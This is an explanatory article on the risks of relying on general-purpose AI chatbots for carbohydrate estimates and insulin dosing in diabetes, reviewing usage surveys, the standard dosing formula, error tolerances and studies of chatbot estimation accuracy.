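# Overreliance on AI chatbots for health and diet decisions: risks to people with diabetes and other at-risk users

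## What people ask chatbots about health and food, and when reliance becomes overreliance

Overreliance on an AI chatbot means relying on its answer more than its reliability for the task warrants. When the question is about health or food, this can quickly have physical consequences. Suppose a person with type 1 diabetes photographs a plate of pasta at lunch, asks ChatGPT how many grams of carbohydrate it contains, reads "60 g" and injects insulin for 60 g. This is plausible because the person needs a number before eating and the chatbot replies in seconds. Whether the injection was sensible or reckless depends on how inaccurate such estimates tend to be and how large an error the person's body can tolerate.

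General-purpose chatbots are built on large language models, programs that have learned statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to compose replies. Their makers did not design them for a particular medical task, and no regulator has authorised them for one. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which all accept photographs as well as typed questions. The same chatbot will draft a cover letter, plan a week of dinners and estimate the carbohydrate in a bowl of rice in much the same fluent tone.

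Insulin is the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose, a sugar in the blood that comes largely from carbohydrate in food. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and depend on injected or pumped insulin for life, as *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Education and Management* notes. Many of them take a fast-acting dose before each meal, based on how much carbohydrate they are about to eat. In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes insulin but responds to it poorly, and production often declines over the years. Many people with type 2 manage with diet and tablets, but others also need insulin. A wrong carbohydrate figure therefore matters soonest for people who use it to set their insulin dose, whichever type they have.

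Too much insulin for a meal causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* puts the threshold at 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), the bottom of a target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. Early signs are shaking and sweating, and a severe episode can cause confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness. Too little insulin raises blood glucose. If the shortage is serious enough, the body burns fat instead, and acids called ketones build up in the blood. This is diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal without treatment. A single lunchtime dose that is too small more often causes an afternoon of high glucose than ketoacidosis, which usually follows a larger or longer shortage, such as during an illness or after an insulin pump fails.

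### Who asks, and what they ask

About a third of American adults put health questions to chatbots. The widely quoted figure of 32% in a year comes from a poll of 1,343 adults by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, in late February and early March. In that poll, 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons.

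Regular use is less common than those figures might suggest, though it is growing fast. A second poll by KFF (2026), in May, found 29% using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the largest recent increases were among first-time users and adults 45 and older, the age group in which type 2 diabetes is most common. Chatbots still trail older sources. In KFF's first poll, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% from a search engine, and YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI tools first.

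In the June survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 25% of adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Food is as common a subject as medicine. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 20% of adults use chatbots for diet and fitness information and 20% for medical advice. The share using them for diet and fitness falls from 30% of adults under 30 to 7% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) reports a survey of 5,660 adults conducted with Gallup in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, the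 most common topic, compared with 58% who had asked about physical symptoms and 46% about the side effects of medicines.

None of these figures isolates people with diabetes, and none counts requests for a carbohydrate estimate or an insulin dose. There is less evidence that people make such requests. Ginger Vieira, a writer who has had type 1 diabetes since 1999, interviewed one user, Kelsey Conover, for a podcast episode titled *ChatGPT Fixed Her Insulin Pump Doses*. Spivey reports in *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* that Monica Agrawal's team at Duke University collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found people asking what dose of a drug they should take. Agrawal worries that the diagnosis or the choice of drug behind such questions may already be wrong. Nobody has published how often these questions concern insulin.

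OpenAI's counts are far larger, since they cover the whole world. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and that one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users do so each week. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) puts the weekly figure at more than 300 million. OpenAI derives these figures from its users' messages and includes questions about comparing insurance plans and disputing bills, so they measure demand for help with healthcare better than they measure medical decisions. OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. This share is less striking than it sounds, because more than 60% of the day falls outside those hours, even before counting weekends, but most of these users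 were still asking when their own clinic was probably closed.

People usually ask chatbots about health for convenience, though a minority do so because they have trouble getting care. Among the AI health users in KFF's first poll, the major reasons included wanting quick information (65%), the cost of seeing a provider (19%), and the lack of a regular provider or an appointment (18%). That last share was 38% among users under 30. PBS spoke to an assistant principal named Wilson, who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and regularly asks ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment needs an appointment or can wait.

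The companies have built products to meet this demand. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and apps such as the food diary MyFitnessPal. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, and subscribers can link it to lab results and data from wearables. On 23 July, OpenAI began opening Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States and ended the separation, so ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation if the user permits it. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of early testers' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space, and gave meal planning as an example of how such questions come up. These products all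 deal with health in general rather than one medical task, so they still fit the definition of a general-purpose chatbot, whatever their legal status.

### What counts as overreliance

Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an overall attitude toward a system, which can be high or low without anyone acting on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from earlier work by Lee and See and adds that reliance involves a fresh judgment in each case. Appropriate reliance therefore means using the AI's answer when it is good enough for the decision and setting it aside when it is not. Overreliance means failing to set aside an inadequate answer, typically by accepting a wrong one unchecked.

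Using a chatbot is not in itself overreliance. For example, a person might ask one how much carbohydrate is in a plate of pasta, then weigh the pasta and rely on that measurement instead. In the first KFF poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The others did not necessarily overrely on AI, since many questions about a mild cold or a recipe don't need a doctor.

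Nor does overreliance require much trust. Among recent users in the West Health survey, only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, yet 14% had skipped a visit to a provider because of what the AI told them. Even if every strong truster were among the skippers, most of the skippers acted without strong trust. The 14% is not a measure of overreliance either, because some of those visits may have been unnecessary. (West Health projects it to 14 million Americans. That is hard to square with its own estimate of 66 million users, 14% of whom would be about 9 million.)

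Overreliance is also different from ignorance of the risk. Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes can still inject insulin based on an unchecked answer because they want to eat, while someone unaware of the risk may check the packet out of habit. In an experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that telling people about the risks lowered their trust without making them more confident about when to rely on AI. A model error is a fault in the answer, whatever the reader does with it. If the chatbot wrongly estimates the pasta at 200 g and the person weighs it instead of accepting the estimate, the chatbot has made an error but the person has not overrelied on it.

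Suppose the lunch contains 40 g of carbohydrate, but the chatbot estimates 60 g and the person injects insulin for 60 g without checking. The dose for the meal is then 50% too large, which may cause hypoglycaemia. This is the standard case of overreliance, in which a person accepts a wrong answer, and it clearly fits the definition.

Now suppose the plate does hold 60 g, so the dose fits and glucose stays in range. But the chatbot's estimates for similar plates often miss by 20 g, and the person had no more reason to believe this one than any other. This is still overreliance, because the definition depends on how reliable the answer is for the task, not on how one lunch turned out. The person was lucky, and the same habit will produce a wrong dose on another day. A researcher who counts only the wrong answers that people accept will miss every such case.

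Users can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good answer, which researchers call underreliance. OpenAI describes the case of Ayrin Santoso in San Francisco, whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family attributed it to fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure and went to hospital because of the reading. OpenAI chose the story to promote its product, and one success cannot establish how often such warnings are right. But if the family had dismissed the warning because AI makes mistakes, the mother would have been harmed. Their response is close to a model of appropriate reliance because they took the answer seriously enough to check it with an instrument that did not depend on the chatbot.

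Whether a chatbot's answer is "good enough" also depends on the alternatives. If the pasta came in a packet with a nutrition label, dosing insulin from a photograph is hard to defend. In a restaurant without labels, the alternative is the person's own guess, and people with type 1 diabetes often miscount carbohydrates too. Robert Wachter, a doctor at UC San Francisco, argues more generally in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) that care is expensive and hard to get, and that advice from these tools is "substantially better than nothing". Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School recommends them before or after a doctor's appointment but advises against using them to decide whether something is an emergency. These views are compatible, since both treat reliance as a question about the particular task.

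The definition depends on a quantity the user seldom knows. A person without medical training usually cannot verify a medical answer, so Zhou and colleagues argue that the practical decision may be whether to ask a chatbot this kind of question at all. Yet in KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI, as were 69% of monthly users. The poll measured confidence rather than skill, so it does not show whether regular users have learned to judge the answers or only that most answers sound right.

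### Why a number is a special kind of answer

People have to interpret most health answers before acting on them. Someone who reads about what raises cholesterol still has to decide what to eat, and may notice while deciding that the information does not fit their situation. But a person can enter a carbohydrate estimate such as "60 g" directly into an insulin pump or dose calculator. DTN-UK, the British diabetes technology network, accepts that chatbots have potential for making a first carbohydrate estimate from a photograph, but warns that they cannot safely recommend insulin doses. For someone who doses by carbohydrate, such an estimate is very close to a dose recommendation.

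A bare number also doesn't show how the chatbot reached it. A figure of 60 g looks the same whether a person weighed the pasta and read the packet or a chatbot guessed the depth of the bowl from a photo taken above. Figures of 40 g or 80 g would also seem plausible for a bowl of pasta. The user can ask for the working and check the listed ingredients and assumed portions, perhaps noticing that the sauce had no cream, but the assumed weights are still guesses from a picture.

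Faults in a chatbot's written advice can also be hard to see. In *Natural Language AI Models and Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a diabetes team reviewed ChatGPT's advice for families of children with type 1 diabetes and judged most of it accurate. But its guidance on high glucose left out home ketone testing, a critical step in assessing the risk of ketoacidosis. A parent new to the disease would probably not notice the gap. Faults in a number are just as hard to see, and there is less time to catch them.

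We don't yet know how readily people act on a chatbot's number. The nearest evidence is a trial of dedicated insulin calculators by Unsworth and colleagues, described in the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. Participants with type 1 diabetes accepted 93.5% of the meal doses from a standard calculator and 78.7% of those from a version that used AI to adapt its advice, and they cut the AI's doses by more. The analysis covered only 33 people, and people have more reason to trust a purpose-built calculator than a chatbot. Participants clearly weren't following the AI blindly, but they still accepted most of its doses. A chatbot's carbohydrate estimate enters the process a step earlier, as an input that the calculator turns into an exact-looking dose.

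## How an error in carbohydrates becomes an error in insulin

A wrong carbohydrate estimate does its harm through the insulin dose that follows from it. People who dose by meal generally use one standard formula, whether they work it out by hand or leave it to a calculator. Amorim, Miranda and Abreu (2023), in *In Silico Validation of Personalized Safe Intervals for Carbohydrate Counting Errors*, give it in this form:

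dose = carbohydrates ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active

The first term covers the food. A person's carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, so someone with a ratio of 10 g per unit needs 6 units for a pasta meal with 60 g of carbohydrate. The second term corrects glucose that is off target before the meal. The correction factor is how far one unit lowers that person's glucose. At 50 mg/dL per unit, a person who starts at 150 mg/dL and aims for 100 adds 1 unit. The last term subtracts insulin still active from earlier doses, because rapid-acting insulin keeps lowering glucose for several hours. If half a unit is still active from a mid-morning snack, the lunchtime dose is 6 + 1 − 0.5 = 6.5 units.

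### From grams to blood glucose

Only the first term contains the carbohydrate estimate, so the effect of an error is easy to derive. An estimate that is too high makes the dose too large by the surplus grams divided by the carbohydrate ratio. Each surplus unit then lowers glucose by the correction factor. This gives a simple rule:

error in glucose ≈ error in grams × correction factor ÷ carbohydrate ratio

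*I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, a test by the diabetes technology blog Diabettech, included a cheese sandwich containing 40 g of carbohydrate. Three models' estimates clustered around 28 g, and a fourth model's averaged about 74 g. For the person above, each gram of error changes glucose by 5 mg/dL. The 28 g estimate is 12 g too low, which would leave them 1.2 units short of insulin and about 60 mg/dL too high. The 74 g estimate is 34 g too high, which would give them 3.4 units too many and push their glucose about 170 mg/dL too low.

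The tolerable error is the largest carbohydrate error that still leaves glucose in the target range after the meal. Amorim and colleagues calculate it by dividing the carbohydrate ratio by the correction factor and multiplying the result by the distance from the target to the nearer edge of the range. With a target of 100 mg/dL and a range of 70 to 180, the nearer edge is 70, which is 30 mg/dL away. The person in our example can therefore overestimate a meal by only 6 g before falling below 70, but could underestimate it by 16 g before passing 180. The 12 g shortfall would leave them in range, at about 160 mg/dL.

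Six grams is a tight limit compared with the average of about 9 g (range 5 to 17 g) across the 33 virtual patients in the simulator that Amorim and colleagues used. The average virtual adult's blood glucose fell by only 2.7 mg/dL for each gram of carbohydrate overcounted. The 34 g error would still lower that adult's glucose by about 90 mg/dL, which is far too much for someone starting at 100 mg/dL.

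The rule breaks down for large errors because glucose cannot fall by 170 mg/dL from a starting point of 100. In practice, the figure means that the person would need sugar well before the insulin had finished working, about 34 g by the same arithmetic.

Another limit is that the rule predicts glucose two to three hours after eating, but glucose often peaks earlier and can leave the range even when the dose is right. Fat and protein make the rise larger and longer, as Talbo, Bishop and colleagues (2025) note in *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery*, and exercise changes it too. The same person's response also varies from day to day. *Substantial Intra-Individual Variability in Post-Prandial Time to Peak* found that the time from meal to glucose peak varied more within the same child than between children. Glucose can therefore leave the range after a correct carbohydrate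 count, and staying in range after one meal is weak evidence that the count was correct.

### Why the two directions differ

The person can correct an underestimate of carbohydrates at the next meal. If the person in our example measures 160 mg/dL before that meal, the correction term adds (160 − 100) ÷ 50 = 1.2 units, the amount missing from the earlier dose. An overestimate can't be corrected this way, because nobody can remove injected insulin. The person has to notice that their glucose is falling and eat, and severe hypoglycaemia can leave them too confused to do so. Treatment targets reflect this difference. Amorim and colleagues cite guidelines that allow up to 25% of the day above range but less than 4% below it.

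Amorim and colleagues point out that complications of chronic high glucose, such as damage to the eyes, kidneys and heart, account for most of the illness and death associated with diabetes, although people fear low glucose more because the danger is immediate. A chatbot that underestimates every meal by 12 g of carbohydrate would slowly add to this damage, especially in someone who rarely checks or corrects their glucose. The error would not normally cause ketoacidosis, because the person's background insulin keeps working. The safety margin is smaller for people who already take too little insulin. Talbo and colleagues report that up to 40% of young people and 20% of adults with type 1 diabetes under-dose or skip insulin to lose weight.

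### How many grams people can absorb

A carbohydrate-counting error of up to 10 g is usually considered acceptable. Roversi, Vettoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trace this convention to an experiment by Smart, Ross and colleagues (2009), *Children and adolescents on intensive insulin therapy maintain postprandial glycaemic control*. On three consecutive days, 31 participants aged 9 to 16 ate lunches containing 50, 60 or 70 g of carbohydrate, and each time they took their usual insulin dose for 60 g. Their blood glucose did not differ between lunches for the first two and a half hours. After that, it was higher with the 70 g lunch, by at most 1.9 mmol/L (34 mg/dL), but still within targets. Low blood glucose was no more common after the 50 g lunch.

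However, misjudging a 60 g meal by 20 g in either direction can cause highs and lows, according to the review *Carbohydrate Counting in Children and Adolescents with Type 1 Diabetes*. The safe limit for these young people therefore seems to be between 10 and 20 g. That is higher than the 6 g in the worked example, partly because the example uses a sensitive person. But the experiment included no toddlers, and it had too few participants to rule out an occasional low after a 10 g overestimate.

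Amorim and colleagues tested their personal limits in the simulator, with 450 meals per virtual patient over 90 days. Among patients whose glucose never left the range when they counted perfectly, errors within the limit reduced time in range by less than one percentage point. Routine overestimates of up to one and a half times the limit added 5 percentage points of time below 70 mg/dL, which is more than the guidelines allow in total. These results support the formula less than they appear to, because the simulation also used it to dose every meal, with ratios set for each virtual patient. They are also weak evidence about the effect of a 34 g error, because one and a half times the limit was only 25 g even for the most tolerant patient.

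Rounding insulin doses uses up some of the margin for error, even when the carbohydrate estimate is exact. The children in *Diurnal Variation of Real-Life Insulin Sensitivity Factor Among Children and Adolescents* injected with pens that deliver insulin in whole or half units. Rounding to a whole unit can change a dose by half a unit, which for the person in our example uses up 25 of the 30 mg/dL they have to spare.

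### Who is exposed

People who inject insulin for each meal get the full effect of the error, since nothing adjusts the dose afterwards. Small children have the smallest margin for error. In the simulator, the average child needed less insulin than the average adult for the same food, but each unit lowered the child's glucose nearly three times as much. Overestimating a meal by 10 g of carbohydrate would lower the child's glucose by about 44 mg/dL and the adult's by about 27 mg/dL.

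Some tablets for type 2 diabetes can also cause low blood sugar. Sulfonylureas, such as gliclazide and glipizide, make the pancreas release insulin whether or not the person eats. People who take them don't usually calculate a dose from grams of carbohydrate, so a wrong estimate for one meal matters less than advice to skip a meal or cut carbohydrates sharply while the dose stays the same.

For someone with type 2 diabetes who takes only metformin, a drug that rarely causes low blood sugar by itself, miscounting carbohydrates doesn't change the dose. Better counting may not help such people much either. *Effects of basic carbohydrate counting versus standard dietary care for glycaemic control* reports a randomised trial in type 2 diabetes. Participants' typical estimation error at the start was 139%, mostly from overestimating, which would be dangerous for someone who injects insulin by meal.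 Training in carbohydrate counting reduced the error far more than standard dietary advice did, but it changed none of the other secondary outcomes, including average glucose and time in range.

Automated insulin pumps read a glucose sensor and adjust background insulin every few minutes, but most still need the user to enter the carbohydrates in a meal. The pump divides that entry by the carbohydrate ratio and delivers a mealtime dose, or bolus. Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues (2020) warn in *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* that these systems can partly make up for too small an entry but cannot mitigate an excessive bolus.

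Talbo and colleagues describe a study of one pump, the MiniMed 780G, in which users could eat up to 20 g of carbohydrate without entering it and see no significant difference in glucose. Leaving out 40 g or more clearly raised time above range. Exact grams may matter less than people think. In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, 43 people aged 12 to 20 spent three months choosing from personal preset meal sizes and three months counting carbohydrates. Time in range was 69.9% with the presets and 70.7% with counting. A chatbot would have a much easier task if it only had to sort a meal into the right preset size, though a badly wrong estimate would still lead to the wrong choice.

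A carbohydrate entry that is too large is harder for the pump to correct. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* describes a test in which 12 adults took 130% of the correct breakfast bolus. Two had glucose levels below 70 mg/dL for a time and three needed extra carbohydrate, compared with none after the correct bolus. Breakfast averaged only 49 g of carbohydrate, so the extra insulin was equivalent to an overestimate of about 15 g.

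In *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, Gingras, Smaoui and colleagues (2018) found no increase in time spent with low glucose when 20 people received insulin for about 20 g more carbohydrate than they ate. This is limited reassurance, because the system could also give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose and that ordinary pumps do not carry, and the participants started breakfast with fairly high glucose. All three lows in the trial followed overestimates, between three and four hours after the meal. With the smaller breakfast, the typical bolus rose by 3.6 units, while background insulin over the next four hours fell by only about 1.4 units. Boughton and colleagues are therefore slightly too strict, since a pump can offset part of a surplus, though it cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

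### Which steps a chatbot performs

A chatbot that calculates an insulin dose from a photo has to identify the food, estimate the portion, convert it to grams of carbohydrate and apply the person's carbohydrate ratio. A mistake at any step carries through to the dose. *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation* expresses the dose error from a misjudged portion as the error in weight, times the share of the food that is carbohydrate, divided by the carbohydrate ratio. If cooked pasta is 30% carbohydrate, misjudging its weight by 100 g changes our person's dose by 3 units.

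Converting a meal to grams of carbohydrate is easier when the user supplies the weights. Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, gave chatbots typed lists of foods and weights, and ChatGPT came within 10 g of the clinicians' figure for nearly every meal. The researchers also converted the errors into insulin doses at several insulin-to-carbohydrate ratios. A 10 g error is 1.25 units for someone whose ratio is 8 g per unit, and 0.67 units at 15 g per unit.

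The final step, dividing the carbohydrate estimate by the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, is easier still. In an informal test, the blog Diabettech showed six chatbots a photo of a large cookie and gave them a ratio of 18 g of carbohydrate per unit of insulin (*In Conversation with…. Carb Counting with AI*). ChatGPT estimated 55 to 65 g and recommended 3 to 3.5 units, while Grok estimated 20 to 30 g and recommended 1.1 to 1.7. Both applied the ratio correctly, but ChatGPT's dose was about twice Grok's. Diabettech credits every chatbot that gave a dose with correct arithmetic, but Perplexity's dose implies 25 to 31 g, which is above its initial estimate of 7 to 22 g. When the blog added that the cookie weighed 105 g, the estimates rose and converged to between 45 and 74 g. Grok then mistakenly used a ratio of 15 g per unit until the user corrected it.

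Claude and Gemini declined to recommend a dose. This is a sensible precaution against errors in the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio or the correction, but it offers little protection against a bad carbohydrate estimate, because anyone who knows their ratio (here, 18) can divide the estimate by it to calculate a dose themselves.

Asking a chatbot to choose the ratio is riskier. Diabettech's *Five AI models, three users, one finding* describes 1,950 requests for pump settings based on real users' data, in which the models mostly gave textbook values. Those values can be far from what a person needs. In *Beyond Glycated Hemoglobin*, adults with type 1 diabetes averaged 7.9 g of carbohydrate per unit of insulin after clinicians had adjusted their doses, while two common rules of thumb gave 12.6 and 14.0. A 60 g meal would call for 7.6 units at the adjusted ratio but fewer than 5 under either rule.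 The rules are meant only as starting points, and a chatbot obscures this when it presents one as a personal setting.

Chatbots also leave insulin that is still active out of the dose calculation. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 questions from imaginary caregivers of children with high glucose and counted how often a model advised an immediate correction dose without an adequate warning about earlier insulin. The rate ranged from 34% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's consumer version, which they tested on 50 of the questions. At 250 mg/dL our person's correction is 3 units, but if 2 units are still active they should take only 1. Taking all 3 would put them about 100 mg/dL below target. Such failures almost disappeared when the question mentioned a recent dose or meal, so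 the models could use this information but often gave advice without requesting it. Real caregivers may include it more often than the test questions did, and a child's care plan may limit how often to correct.

Purpose-built dose calculators close most of these gaps. They apply stored settings to a carbohydrate figure that the user enters or confirms. *AIDCare*, a 2026 prototype, lets only clinicians change the carbohydrate ratio and correction factor, subtracts active insulin automatically and caps the dose. These safeguards don't correct a wrong carbohydrate figure, and a cap catches only extreme entries. The system that Gingras and colleagues tested limited each bolus to 21% of a person's daily insulin, or about 9 units for someone who uses 43.5 units a day. The 74 g estimate for the cheese sandwich calls for 7.4 units at our person's ratio, so the cap would not reduce it.

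Estimates from photos can still help. In *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes*, Piazza, Laesser and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 adults with automated insulin pumps to estimate carbohydrates by their usual methods or with SNAQ, an app that uses photos and a phone's depth sensor. Users could accept or change the app's estimate before entering it in the pump. After three weeks, time in range was 6.6 percentage points higher with SNAQ, with no significant change in time spent with low blood sugar. SNAQ is a dedicated food app that measures volume, so the result does not carry over to a chatbot's estimate from an ordinary photo. It is unclear why SNAQ helped, since the two groups did not differ significantly in the carbohydrates they entered or the insulin they used.

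## How close chatbot estimates of carbohydrates and calories come

A chatbot's carbohydrate estimates can be right on average even when every one of them is wrong. Suppose it estimates the carbohydrate in four meals that contain 30, 40, 60 and 70 g, and answers 45, 60, 40 and 55 g. The errors are +15, +20, −20 and −15 g. The bias, which is the average of these errors, is zero because the overestimates and underestimates cancel. The individual error, which is the distance between one estimate and the true value for that meal, is 15 or 20 g every time. The person in the earlier example, whose glucose changes by 5 mg/dL per gram of error, would end up 75 to 100 mg/dL off target after each of these meals.

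Researchers usually summarise individual errors with either the mean absolute error or the limits of agreement. The mean absolute error ignores whether each estimate is too high or too low, and for these four meals it is 17.5 g. The limits of agreement are the bias plus and minus about two standard deviations, a range that should contain about 95% of individual errors. For these meals, they would be roughly 40 g either way.

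Bias matters most to people counting calories to lose weight, because they need an accurate total over several weeks, and overestimates and underestimates can cancel over that time. People who take insulin with meals dose for one meal at a time, so an underestimate at dinner does not undo an overestimate at lunch. Bias is also easier to correct than scatter, because a user who knows that a chatbot overestimates by 10% can subtract about 10%.

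### Estimates from photographs

In *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, Li (2026) tested eight models on photographs of 802 meals in October 2026. The photographs came from a feeding trial in Perth, Australia, where staff weighed every food and drink before and after the meal and dietitians then assigned the nutrient values. Li compared three procedures: sending only a photo from before the meal; sending before and after photos in separate requests and subtracting the second estimate from the first; and sending both photos in one request. Most of the results are for calories.

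The first three columns below give the mean absolute error per meal, as a percentage of the average meal's energy. The last two cover whole days, with both photos in one request.

| Model | One photo | Subtraction | Both photos | Daily energy, 95% limits | Daily carbohydrate, bias (95% limits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 24.7% | 36.5% | 24.9% | −53% to +29% | +1% (−40% to +43%) |
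| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.2% | 25.1% | 21.8% | −41% to +40% | +14% (−33% to +62%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.1% | 21.2% | 20.5% | −25% to +49% | +25% (−24% to +75%) |
| GPT-6 luna | 23.9% | 26.2% | 21.0% | −38% to +30% | +12% (−31% to +55%) |
| GPT-6.1 sol | 26.9% | 23.7% | 19.5% | −31% to +38% | +16% (−26% to +58%) |
| GPT-6 astra | 27.6% | 22.5% | 19.0% | −27% to +42% | +21% (−23% to +64%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.9% | 18.5% | 16.7% | −28% to +27% | +11% (−25% to +47%) |
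| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.9% | 21.2% | 18.2% | −25% to +34% | +11% (−29% to +51%) |

With a single photo, which is closest to what someone has when choosing a mealtime dose, the average error ranged from 152 to 205 kcal per meal across models. Li compared the estimates with what people ate, so food left on the tray counted as an error. This made Claude Sonnet 5.5 look far better than it was. It underestimated the food served by an average of 104 kcal per meal, but participants left an average of 103 kcal. Its bias against the amount eaten was therefore only −1 kcal, the smallest of the eight models, although its average error at a single meal was 24%.

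Subtracting the estimate for the leftovers from the estimate for the full tray underestimated intake for six of the eight models, by 8% to 34%, because the models still estimate hundreds of kilocalories for a nearly empty tray. Li cites an earlier test of 26 models by Nakagawa and Yamamoto, in which the typical estimate for an almost empty tray was 39% to 83% of the estimate for the full one, depending on the model. Even at 39%, a model that estimated 600 kcal for a full lunch would estimate 234 kcal for the finished tray, and subtraction would give an intake of only 366 kcal. Li concludes that subtraction failed, which is slightly harsh because it still did better than the single photo for five models. Sending both photos together did better than subtraction for all eight.

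Li multiplied each one-photo estimate by about 0.87, the average share of their food that other participants ate. For the four models that overestimated most from a single photo, this crude correction gave more than half the benefit of a second photo. It cut Claude Opus 5.5's error from 30.1% to 22.7%, but slightly increased the errors of Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The second photo improved on the correction by 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points, mainly in meals with a lot left over, but it is taken after the meal, too late to help with a dose injected before eating.

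The models were worse at judging weight than their energy figures suggest. In a version of the test that also asked for grams, all eight underestimated the weight eaten, by 12% to 37%. GPT-6 astra was about 20% too low on weight but 2% too high on energy, so it must have assigned about a quarter too many calories to each gram. Drinks may explain part of this, because the trial staff weighed them and a model asked for grams of "food" might leave them out. Apart from that, its energy estimate was close because two sizeable errors again cancelled out.

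Over whole days, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost the same bias (−0.6% and −0.5%), but Sonnet's limits of agreement were about 40% either way and Gemini's about 28%. Before the main test, Li set two thresholds, an average error within 10% and limits within 30%, neither of which has any clinical standing. Six models met the first with both photos, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash met the second. It did so narrowly, and the statistical uncertainty around its limits extends past 30%. On the median day of 2,017 kcal, its estimate could be about 565 kcal too low or 545 kcal too high. It came within 191 kcal on 57% of days.

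Choosing a more powerful model did not reliably reduce errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash had narrower limits than Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, and asking for more reasoning helped only the smallest model, Haiku 5.5. The others changed by less than one percentage point. The reason may be that the photographs lack some of the necessary information, such as the depth of a bowl or the oil in a sauce, but Li's design doesn't allow the possible causes to be separated.

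#### Carbohydrate in the same meals

The models did worse on carbohydrate than on energy, and seven of the eight erred in the more dangerous direction, overestimating the day's carbohydrate by 11% to 25% on average. For someone who eats 200 g a day, Gemini 3.8 Flash's limits run from 50 g too low to 94 g too high. If one unit of insulin covers 10 g, a 94 g overestimate would mean more than 9 extra units over the day.

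These figures can't be compared directly with the 10 g error that people can usually tolerate at one meal. Li reports carbohydrate only for whole days and only with both photos. Percentage errors are probably larger for single meals, since some errors cancel out when three meals are added together.

Some of the overestimate may come from differing definitions of carbohydrate. Australian food tables usually exclude fibre and American ones include it, and Li's prompt did not specify which definition to use. If the Perth dietitians excluded fibre and the chatbot included it, a day with 200 g of carbohydrate and 25 g of fibre would be overestimated by 12.5% for that reason alone. That is about the size of the smaller biases in the table, but it would not explain the wide limits. The difference would still matter for dosing, because a person's carbohydrate ratio is based on how they count, and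 a chatbot that counts differently without saying so will lead to the wrong dose.

### Why estimates drift toward a typical serving

All eight models in Li's test overestimated intake on light-eating days relative to heavy-eating days. Each doubling of true intake lowered the percentage error by 11 to 22 points. With a photograph, the error could come from misestimating the portion size or from miscalculating the energy in a correctly estimated portion.

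Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026), in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, removed the first possibility by stating each food's weight. They asked seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for the energy in 168 foods at nine weights each. The weights ranged from a quarter to four times the default amount, which a US dietary survey assumes when someone does not say how much they ate.

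Their main measure is elasticity, the proportional change in the estimate for a given proportional change in the weight. If a model's estimate is correct at a typical portion, its estimate at any other weight is roughly:

estimate = true value at typical portion × (weight ÷ typical weight)^elasticity

An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the food doubles the estimate. At an elasticity of 0.7, doubling the food multiplies the estimate by 2^0.7, so it rises by about 62% instead of 100%. A model with the wrong calories per gram can still have an elasticity of 1 if it is off by the same percentage at every weight.

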